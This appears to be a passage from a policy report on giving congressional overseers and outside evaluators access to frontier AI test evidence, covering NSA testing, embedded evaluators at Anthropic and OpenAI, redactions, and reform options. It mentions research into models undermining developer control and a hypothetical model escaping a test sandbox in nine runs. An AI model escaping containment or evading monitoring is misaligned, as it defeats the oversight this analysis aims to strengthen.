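The center lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April. Khanna wrote that many people blamed his departure on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall succeeded him and resigned in July, though Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent institute, has been acting director since then.

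The center stopped publishing gradually. Reports that officials had ordered it to stop appeared in June, but its assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July. In August, Khanna complained about a narrower gap, the lack of published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. According to Burke, the center had stopped publishing by November. Aides without clearances then had no new reports from the center to read for the government's view of a new model.

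The White House has also taken more control of the center. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told Burke that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but the source for the planned move was a White House official, so the shift toward White House control is fairly clear.

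A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The White House did not answer Burke's specific questions but said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his science advisory council for a report on AI risks.

Some critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to suit the industry or the president. Others think closer ties to Trump could bring the center more influence and money. The move could also make evidence harder for overseers to obtain, because presidents tend to guard White House records more closely than those of departments. In the lawsuit, the government is already relying on the confidentiality of presidential communications.

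Budd, a Republican, supported a role for both agencies. In his June letter, he praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise but argued that the center's published work helped outside researchers build better tests. If he is right, stopping publication also makes it harder for those researchers to keep up, and they are the people best placed to check the NSA's work.

### Whether the NSA should judge its own tests

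Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. No qualified outsider has to validate either step, so nobody is in a position to catch mistakes.

A test might accidentally give a model a hint, making it look more dangerous than it is, or stop a model too early, making it look safe. If the threshold came from the same faulty tests, the agency could apply it consistently and still misjudge every model. The surveillance court's experience also shows that the NSA can misdescribe its own systems for years without anyone outside noticing.

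The NSA may also have an interest in the outcome of the tests. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the NSA will probably use the models it tests. Designating a powerful hacking model as covered could help the agency get it before the public does, which might tempt the agency to set the threshold for designation low. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and an outsider could not find out without access to the tests.

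The case for the NSA is that few organizations know as much about hacking, and that splitting the work among several bodies would take longer than a 30-day window allows. These are good reasons to let the agency run the tests and make urgent decisions, but poor reasons to have no outside check, since a cleared reviewer could examine the method before any model arrived and audit past results afterwards. Liu would leave the final decision with government officials but have federally funded research centers assess the tests. Many of the people needed for such a review already hold clearances, so the government could arrange one without publishing any test questions.

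## How AI companies admit outside specialists

An expert who isn't admitted to the NSA's tests may still be able to study the same model at the company that built it. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. The companies choose the evaluators and largely set the terms, so an evaluator faces many of the same obstacles as an applicant for a security clearance.

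Outsiders used to test models mostly from a distance and shortly before release. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported such tests since GPT-4. Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, thinks these tests come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model could also do serious damage inside the company before anyone outside has used it. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had something to gain, but the break-in supports its case.

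### A private clearance system

The table compares a government clearance with the terms that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepted from OpenAI in November. The terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Step | Government clearance | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | An agency or congressional office sponsors the person | OpenAI makes an agreement with the organization |
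| Vetting | Adjudicators apply 13 national guidelines | OpenAI approves each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Limits | Officials decide who needs to know each secret | The agreement sets the scope, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Officials can review a report for secrets first | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions |
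| Disputes | A refused applicant can appeal, usually within the executive branch | Transluce can complain to executives and then to a board committee |

Anyone who applies for a clearance can read the 13 guidelines beforehand, but no comparable public rules bind the companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent testing, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. But a voluntary standard can't oblige a company to admit anyone or explain a refusal.

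An organization that OpenAI doesn't choose also has nobody to appeal to. Transluce, which OpenAI did choose, can complain about access, redactions and other conditions of its assessment. Its complaint can go as far as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. This process gives some leverage to an evaluator that OpenAI has already admitted, although the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

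Companies can admit outside specialists much faster than the government can clear them. OpenAI announced its first agreements 65 days after promising to admit embedded evaluators, less than half the average wait for a Top Secret clearance. OpenAI already knew some of the evaluators, which helped. METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in in August, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's methods for preventing deception. But the groups a company can admit fastest often have a working relationship with it to protect.

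### The September pledges

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Both companies also made a vaguer promise to the government, which they could keep while showing outside evaluators very little. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that companies pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

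Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the accord but fell short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI had published seven principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them was that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

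### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18 and METR's access on October 15. It is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI announced four agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Team and length | Task | Access |
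| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Faculty, its AI business, leads the work | Test models and their safeguards | Comparable to an employee's |
| METR, at Anthropic | A METR team | Assess risks | "Employee-like" |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and some staff |
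| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Researchers who study the insides of models | Monitor and debug training | The internals of models |
| METR, at OpenAI | METR researchers, for the first of two planned assessments | Look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own checks may have missed | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

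Anthropic described broader access than OpenAI did. It said embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to employees. But it also said many details were still being worked out, so its promises are harder to check than OpenAI's narrower terms.

OpenAI gives each evaluator the access OpenAI thinks the assessment requires. METR, for example, will examine the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. METR can decide what to look for, but the first phase covers only that run. Transluce gets access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited written reasoning. It can ask for more and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce said this was not comparable to employee-level access.

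Apollo Research's investigation is the most ambitious. It will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of its models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

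These assessments are short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Otherwise, a problem that starts the week after an evaluator leaves could go unnoticed. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week assessment with a broader one in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

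#### Who pays

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, although Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

In October Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but Faculty's evaluation team might if Anthropic becomes its main customer.

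Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's agreement to return in 2027.

Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to make their models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had declined. An overseer should not treat Goodfire's work as an independent audit, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

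### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator about problems that no document mentions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be free to talk to staff. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also pointed out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet.

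Access terms can also limit how evaluators use what employees tell them. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Under terms that Mowshowitz quoted, Apollo could not publish this unless it verified it independently or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

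A rule like this is reasonable, since the engineer could be wrong. But an employee who knows the company will hear about the conversation may decide to say nothing.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI may have made employees more cautious. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

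The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact there. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the others gave different explanations. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. In a joint letter on October 8, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns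 about one of OpenAI's models to the press. They also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the decision to METR.

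OpenAI has confirmed the dismissals and a general accusation about sensitive information. The claim that contact with METR was the reason rests on Korbak's account of a conversation. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can share something useful with an evaluator and still break a company rule. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without seeing the rule and what he shared. Critics of the government's 2025 clearance revocations had the same difficulty.

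The three feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so the first fear did not come true. The November terms were narrower than Altman's pledge, but there is no public evidence that the firings were the reason. The firings could still discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, as the three warned in their letter, especially while the exact offense remains secret.

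### Who controls the reports

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

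The two said the companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Both companies insisted on strict control until at least October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have changed its position with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what methods to use, what to conclude and what to publish. But with new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it and, if this right covers Accenture, can also approve the firm's reports. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

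Reuters based its account on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirmed part of it. The terms OpenAI's evaluators later announced are also broadly consistent with what OpenAI told Reuters. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but cannot object to a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, apart from redactions, and can say if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

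Transluce also accepted a more serious restriction, which bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model deceived its users while the models already on sale did not, its public report could discuss only the models on sale. Only the Safety and Security Committee would receive the full findings. This defeats part of the purpose of embedding evaluators, which is to catch problems before a model's release.

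For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential details METR could make public.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the company's research. NPR reported that the findings had raised concerns about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

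Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. The worry is plausible, since a competitor would like to know which uses of AI had helped Anthropic most.

The report is still worth reading because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it, so its estimate does not rest only on what remains in the public version. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. If Anthropic had been using its control over confidential information to suppress embarrassing conclusions, that would have been an obvious one to remove.

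But readers can't check METR's estimate. It might rest on several kinds of evidence that agree, or mainly on one that another expert would have discounted. The public also has to accept Anthropic's judgment that the missing evidence would help its competitors, because only people who have seen the evidence can assess that claim.

Anthropic's amended securities filing, published five days later, partly supports METR's estimate but does not confirm it. The company said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

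A senator could reasonably cite METR's report as evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up considerably. She would have much more trouble using it to write a law that takes effect when progress reaches a particular rate. She would need to know exactly how METR measured the rate and how uncertain the measurement was, and she would probably want her own expert to read the unredacted version.

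### How much secrecy the companies need

In September more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least five things:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
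- **Variety.** Companies admit several organizations with different expertise and let them disclose disagreements.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their findings, evidence and terms of access. Companies can redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies cannot punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues if they reach them.
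- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar work would see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can talk privately with relevant staff.

The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Vinh Nguyen, the NSA data scientist who lost his clearance in 2025. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed and would benefit directly from better terms. Their interest is a reason to examine the conditions carefully, but it doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

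Both companies at least partly meet the condition on variety, since each has admitted several organizations. OpenAI clearly does not meet the condition on access. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is also hard to reconcile with the Forum's wording, which would allow only temporary redactions. Anthropic's promise of access comes closer, but its right to approve new firms' reports conflicts with full editorial control. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so its other dealings with Anthropic could matter as well.

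The companies have a serious case for some secrecy. An evaluator who watches a model in training could learn methods that took years to develop and then join a competitor. Anthropic also argues that some safety information could help malicious actors. For example, a detailed account of how a model's safeguards failed might show a criminal how to get around them.

These concerns justify checks on who comes in and what leaves the building, but they are a weaker reason to limit what a vetted evaluator sees inside. GovAI argues that embedded assessments can provide deeper access under stronger security controls, because the evaluator works on the company's premises. OpenAI already requires evaluators to use a secure environment on site and has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. With those protections, showing an evaluator additional relevant records should add little risk.

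Some proposed safeguards could weaken the evaluations. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having company employees observe embedded teams. That might prevent theft, but staff would be less willing to speak candidly in front of a colleague from management. Another idea was to bar evaluators from working at competing companies at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban evidently does not apply to whole organizations. Applying it to individuals would protect secrets with less harm to the evaluations, although even that could be a problem when so few people have the necessary skills.

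Publication is harder to settle. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies consider most valuable can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. If the best evidence that a model is dangerous also reveals how the company trained it, no public report can satisfy both the company and the evaluators. Giving someone outside the company an unredacted copy would help. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its announcement does not provide for a copy to go to Congress or a regulator.

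## Ways to bring qualified experts in sooner and more independently

An unredacted report would help Congress only if Congress had someone who was qualified to judge it and allowed to read it. Seven reforms could bring such experts in earlier or make them less dependent on the custodian. Each reform changes a different step, so an expert helped at one step can still be blocked at another.

| Design | What it changes | Who would hold the power | Main cost | How it could fail |
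| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roster of cleared experts | When the investigation happens | The office that picks the members | Vetting, pay and training | Members have conflicts of interest or outdated skills |
| More SCI places for aides | Which aides can apply | The House or Senate | More people to vet | Offices choose generalists |
| Right to bring a named expert | Need-to-know | The overseer | More people know each secret | The custodian shares less |
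| Deadlines and written reasons | How long decisions take | The custodian, under more pressure | Staff time | Officials refuse quickly to meet the deadline |
| Independent appeal | Refusals and revocations | Reviewers outside the agency | More people see security files | The decision comes too late |
| FFRDCs as assessors | Who examines the evidence | The agency that sponsors the center | Contracts and extra time | The center avoids upsetting its sponsor |
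| Graded access | How much each person sees | The custodian, unless a law sets the grades | Secure computers and rooms | Everyone gets the lowest grade |

### A standing roster

With a roster, an office would choose machine-learning specialists and sponsor them for clearances in advance, so that it wouldn't have to wait for the clearances when a dispute arose. The surveillance court's list of advisers works in much the same way, but it serves only the court.

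The roster would have to be fairly long. Reviewing both weights and logs takes about five kinds of expertise. Suppose each specialist has a 50 percent chance of being unavailable for a given case, perhaps because they own shares in the company under review. With four specialists of each kind, the chance of having at least one of each available is only 72 percent. With six of each kind, or 30 people, it is 92 percent. The 50 percent is a guess. Conflicts of interest could be more common, since AI companies employ so many of the people with these skills.

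At 2023 prices, 30 Top Secret investigations would cost about $162,000. Paying the experts and keeping them up to date would probably cost much more. A specialist who last tested a model two years ago might not know how current models cheat.

The rule against requesting unnecessary clearances is a bigger obstacle than money. Congress could satisfy the rule by giving roster members regular classified work, such as reviewing one past AI test a year. This work would give them a real need for their clearances and keep their skills current.

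If the NSA ran the roster of cleared experts, it would be choosing the people who scrutinize it. GAO would be better suited to run it because it works for Congress and already employs technologists. Even then, the executive branch could revoke an expert's clearance, and an agency could still decide that a cleared expert had no need to know.

### More places, and a right to bring someone

The House could lift its ban on SCI for personal aides without the executive branch's agreement. The American Governance Institute's proposal of one aide per member would create up to 435 places, but members could fill them all with people who had never read an evaluation log. The House could also set aside about ten places for a shared office of technologists that any member could consult. Ten people could not help every member at once, and House leaders would probably decide whose requests came first.

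A rule could give overseers the right to bring one named, suitably cleared expert whenever an agency shows them technical evidence. The agency could object in writing to that particular person on security grounds, but it could not insist that the overseer come alone. This would change the need-to-know decision, where custodians have the most discretion. With this right, Senator Rockefeller could have taken a cleared engineer to his 2003 briefing.

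A president might argue that this right interferes with his constitutional control of secrets. An agency could also respond by showing overseers less, for example by replacing documents with a spoken briefing. The right should therefore cover briefings and the records behind them. Some members would choose a loyal ally over a good engineer, and no rule can entirely prevent this.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

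In 2004, Congress told agencies to aim to decide 90 percent of clearance applications within an average of 60 days, in the same law that gave presidential transition teams a head start on clearances. More than 20 years later, the average for the fastest 90 percent was still well above 60 days, even for Secret clearances.

Because unresolved doubts count against an applicant, a stricter deadline might lead officials to refuse people whom a longer investigation would have cleared. Automatic approval when the deadline passes would be worse, since it could admit a dangerous person whose file was still waiting for review.

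Deadlines are better suited to need-to-know decisions about people who already have clearances. An agency could have 14 days to answer a committee's request, and if it missed the deadline, the agency head would have to explain the delay to the committee. Officials should also give specific reasons for a refusal, because a committee can do little with a statement that access is not in the national interest. If an agency says that an annex names a source, for example, the committee can ask for a copy without the name.

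A right to appeal would help experts whom an agency refuses or removes. A panel of inspectors general can already review some claims that an agency revoked a clearance to punish a whistleblower, but it can only recommend a remedy. Congress could create a similar panel for experts who work for overseers and let it make binding decisions. *Egan* leaves some room for this, though the executive branch would almost certainly challenge it in court.

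Reviewers hearing an appeal would need access to the security file, which might identify an informant. The appeal could also take longer than the review the expert was supposed to join, so the overseer should be able to send a substitute while the appeal is pending.

### Federally funded research centers

The government could also rely on organizations whose staff are already cleared. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are privately run, but each works for a government sponsor. In a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, Mingyan Liu recommended that the Defense Department designate some FFRDCs as outside assessors for the classified testing program.

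She named four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The centers would assess the standards the government uses to evaluate frontier models, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. Liu compared this to FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services after an outside assessment. She also wanted the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would at least show other organizations how to qualify for early access to models.

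Liu accepted that another layer of review would take time and money, but she thought this was manageable because these centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

#### How independent they would be

Liu's main argument for independence is that the centers' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. The centers don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered. This is an advantage over an evaluator that hopes for another contract from the company it is judging.

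The centers are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four. The NSA sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be checking its own sponsor's work. Liu counts the centers' working relationships with the testing agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would make the work easier, but they would also make it harder for the centers to tell the NSA that its tests were flawed.

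An earlier proposal from the Federation of American Scientists has a similar weakness. It called for a new center at the Commerce Department that would be "independent of commercial interests", but the proposal's title described the center as supporting the administration's AI agenda. A congressional committee needs experts who are independent of the administration as well as of companies.

A sponsor can also drop advisers it no longer wants. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract for JASON, a group of scientists who had advised the government on defense since 1960. The group survived because the agency in charge of nuclear weapons took over the contract. JASON is not an FFRDC. FFRDCs have longer-term agreements that give them more protection, and federal contracting rules call for them to be objective. But their managers still know that the sponsor will decide whether to renew the agreement.

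These centers would therefore be a good choice for checking an AI company's claims, but not for checking the NSA on Congress's behalf. To check the NSA, Congress could turn to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Most of them are also FFRDCs, but their main sponsor is not one of the three agencies responsible for the tests. Sending each report to the committees and the sponsor at the same time would also make it harder for the sponsor to soften the findings.

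### Reserving the weights for a few people

Custodians often treat access as a choice between admitting an expert and keeping them out. Graded access would give each person only what their question requires:

1. The test method, the settings and a table of results.
2. Logs with the most sensitive details removed.
3. Complete logs, with search tools, in a secure room.
4. Permission to run new tests or examine activations on the custodian's computers.
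5. Permission to fine-tune a copy of the model on those computers.

A committee might send ten aides to the first grade, four specialists to the third and one or two to the fifth. The custodian would have to pay for the secure computers, which could be expensive for a large model.

When access is graded, custodians might leave everyone at the lowest grade. To prevent this, reviewers should be able to name a question they can't answer with their current access and get a written reply within a few days. Dividing the evidence among reviewers can also hide problems. If the person reading the logs can't talk to the person testing the model, neither may realize that the test used the wrong version, so at least one member of the team should see everything.

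A published report should also state how much the reviewers saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits that use companies' confidential information. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. With such a label, a senator could tell a brief audit from a deep investigation without understanding the methods.

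### How much an extra person adds to the risk of a leak

Most of these designs let more people see the evidence. If each of *n* people independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values of *p* in the table are illustrative, since nobody has good data on how often cleared experts leak.

| Chance that each person leaks | 8 people | 9 people | 50 people | 1,000 people |
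| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 39% | Nearly 100% |

If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a secret, adding one expert to a group of eight raises the risk of a leak by about 0.1 percentage points. Adding the same expert to a group of 1,000 raises it by only 0.04 points, because the secret is already likely to leak. The second case resembles the NSA surveillance program, where the White House cited the risk of leaks when it excluded committee staff.

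If each of the Gang of Eight brought a separate expert, the group would grow to 16 and the risk would double to 1.6 percent. If they shared two experts, one for each party, the risk would be 1.0 percent. This is a good reason to share experts when a secret is especially dangerous.

Only people who see the secret count toward *n*, so a roster of 30 cleared experts adds two if only two of them see it.

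The formula treats leaks as independent, but a single hacked computer could expose everyone's notes, and a bitter political fight could tempt several people to leak at once. It also ignores that some people are far more likely to leak than others, and that larger groups make leakers harder to trace, which might embolden them. It counts a leaked test score and a stolen copy of the weights as equally bad, although the theft could do much more damage. It also leaves out the harm that can result if nobody notices a flawed test.

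### What European and American law provide

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a company's general-purpose AI model. These experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. The Commission's AI Office can conduct an evaluation if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

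The Commission can request access, including to source code, through a software connection or other technical means. These experts, like everyone who helps apply the Act, must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so they could find something important about an American company's model and be unable to share the details with Congress. The Act also does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it gives no access to classified government tests.

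In 2025 the Commission adopted rules for the scientific panel and invited applications for up to 60 places. Under the Act's timetable, the powers to evaluate models and fine their providers took effect on August 2, 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they work.

The main American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require an annual outside audit of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying.

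The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. These verifiers would judge whether the company's safety measures were good enough, including for models it used only internally. The table compares their powers with those of the Commission's experts.

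| Question | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the experts? | The Commission | The company, from licensed organizations |
| When do they work? | When the Commission orders an evaluation | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| What can they see? | The model, through a software connection or other means, including source code | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary |
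| Who gets the full findings? | The Commission | The Commerce Department, and the attorney general on request |
| What is the maximum penalty for refusing access? | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation for each day |

The European penalty is much larger for a big company. A company with annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A single violation of the American bill would have to continue for more than four years to cost that much.

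The American bill is stronger in other ways. Verifiers would work continuously, whereas the Commission first has to decide that an evaluation is needed. Companies could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect their secrets, and verifiers would have to report any important limits on their access. Verifiers would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. These terms are considerably better than the ones OpenAI's embedded evaluators accepted in November.

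But the company would still choose its verifier. The licensing rules would require independence from the AI industry, and the department could revoke a license, but a verifier might still be lenient with a client it wanted to keep. The clause giving verifiers access to records, staff and systems doesn't list model weights, so a company could argue that a verifier didn't reasonably need to fine-tune its model.

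Much would depend on a new under secretary of commerce, who would license the verifiers and settle disputes over redactions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. The post suggests this may be a drafting accident.

Congress would get little information under the bill. The under secretary would send it anonymized figures on safety incidents each year, and GAO would report on the market for verifiers. Some committees would also receive copies of any emergency orders restricting a model and any technical assessment behind them. The bill gives no committee a right to see the unredacted reports or to send in its own expert. It would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for auditors to get access to model weights.

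Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of them, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add language on containing AI models. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the bill's referral to committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

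### A committee with a disputed log

Suppose an employee of an AI company contacts a congressional committee on February 1, 2027. The company has said that its new model failed to escape from a secure test environment in all 300 attempts. The employee says there were 340 attempts, and that the model escaped in nine of the 40 the company left out.

With no escapes in 300 attempts, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. Including the 40 excluded runs, the model escaped nine times in 340 attempts, or 2.6 percent. But the company may have had a good reason to exclude those runs, such as a broken lock that let the model out without any effort.

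#### If the company holds the logs

No one needs a clearance to read the logs of a company's private test. On the first day, the committee should tell the company to preserve every log from the test, the list of all attempts, and any messages about excluding attempts. It should ask for several months of records so that the request does not identify the employee.

The committee then hires two specialists, one in testing AI models and one in computer security. If a roster existed, the committee could use it to find people already checked for conflicts of interest. The committee can agree that the specialists will work on the company's premises, copy nothing and be searched for storage devices when they leave. It should refuse to let the company choose which extracts they see, watch them as they read, or edit their conclusions.

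If the company refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, provided the chair or a majority agrees. Enforcing it in court could take longer than the model stays on the market, so the committee would probably do better to negotiate, with the subpoena as a threat.

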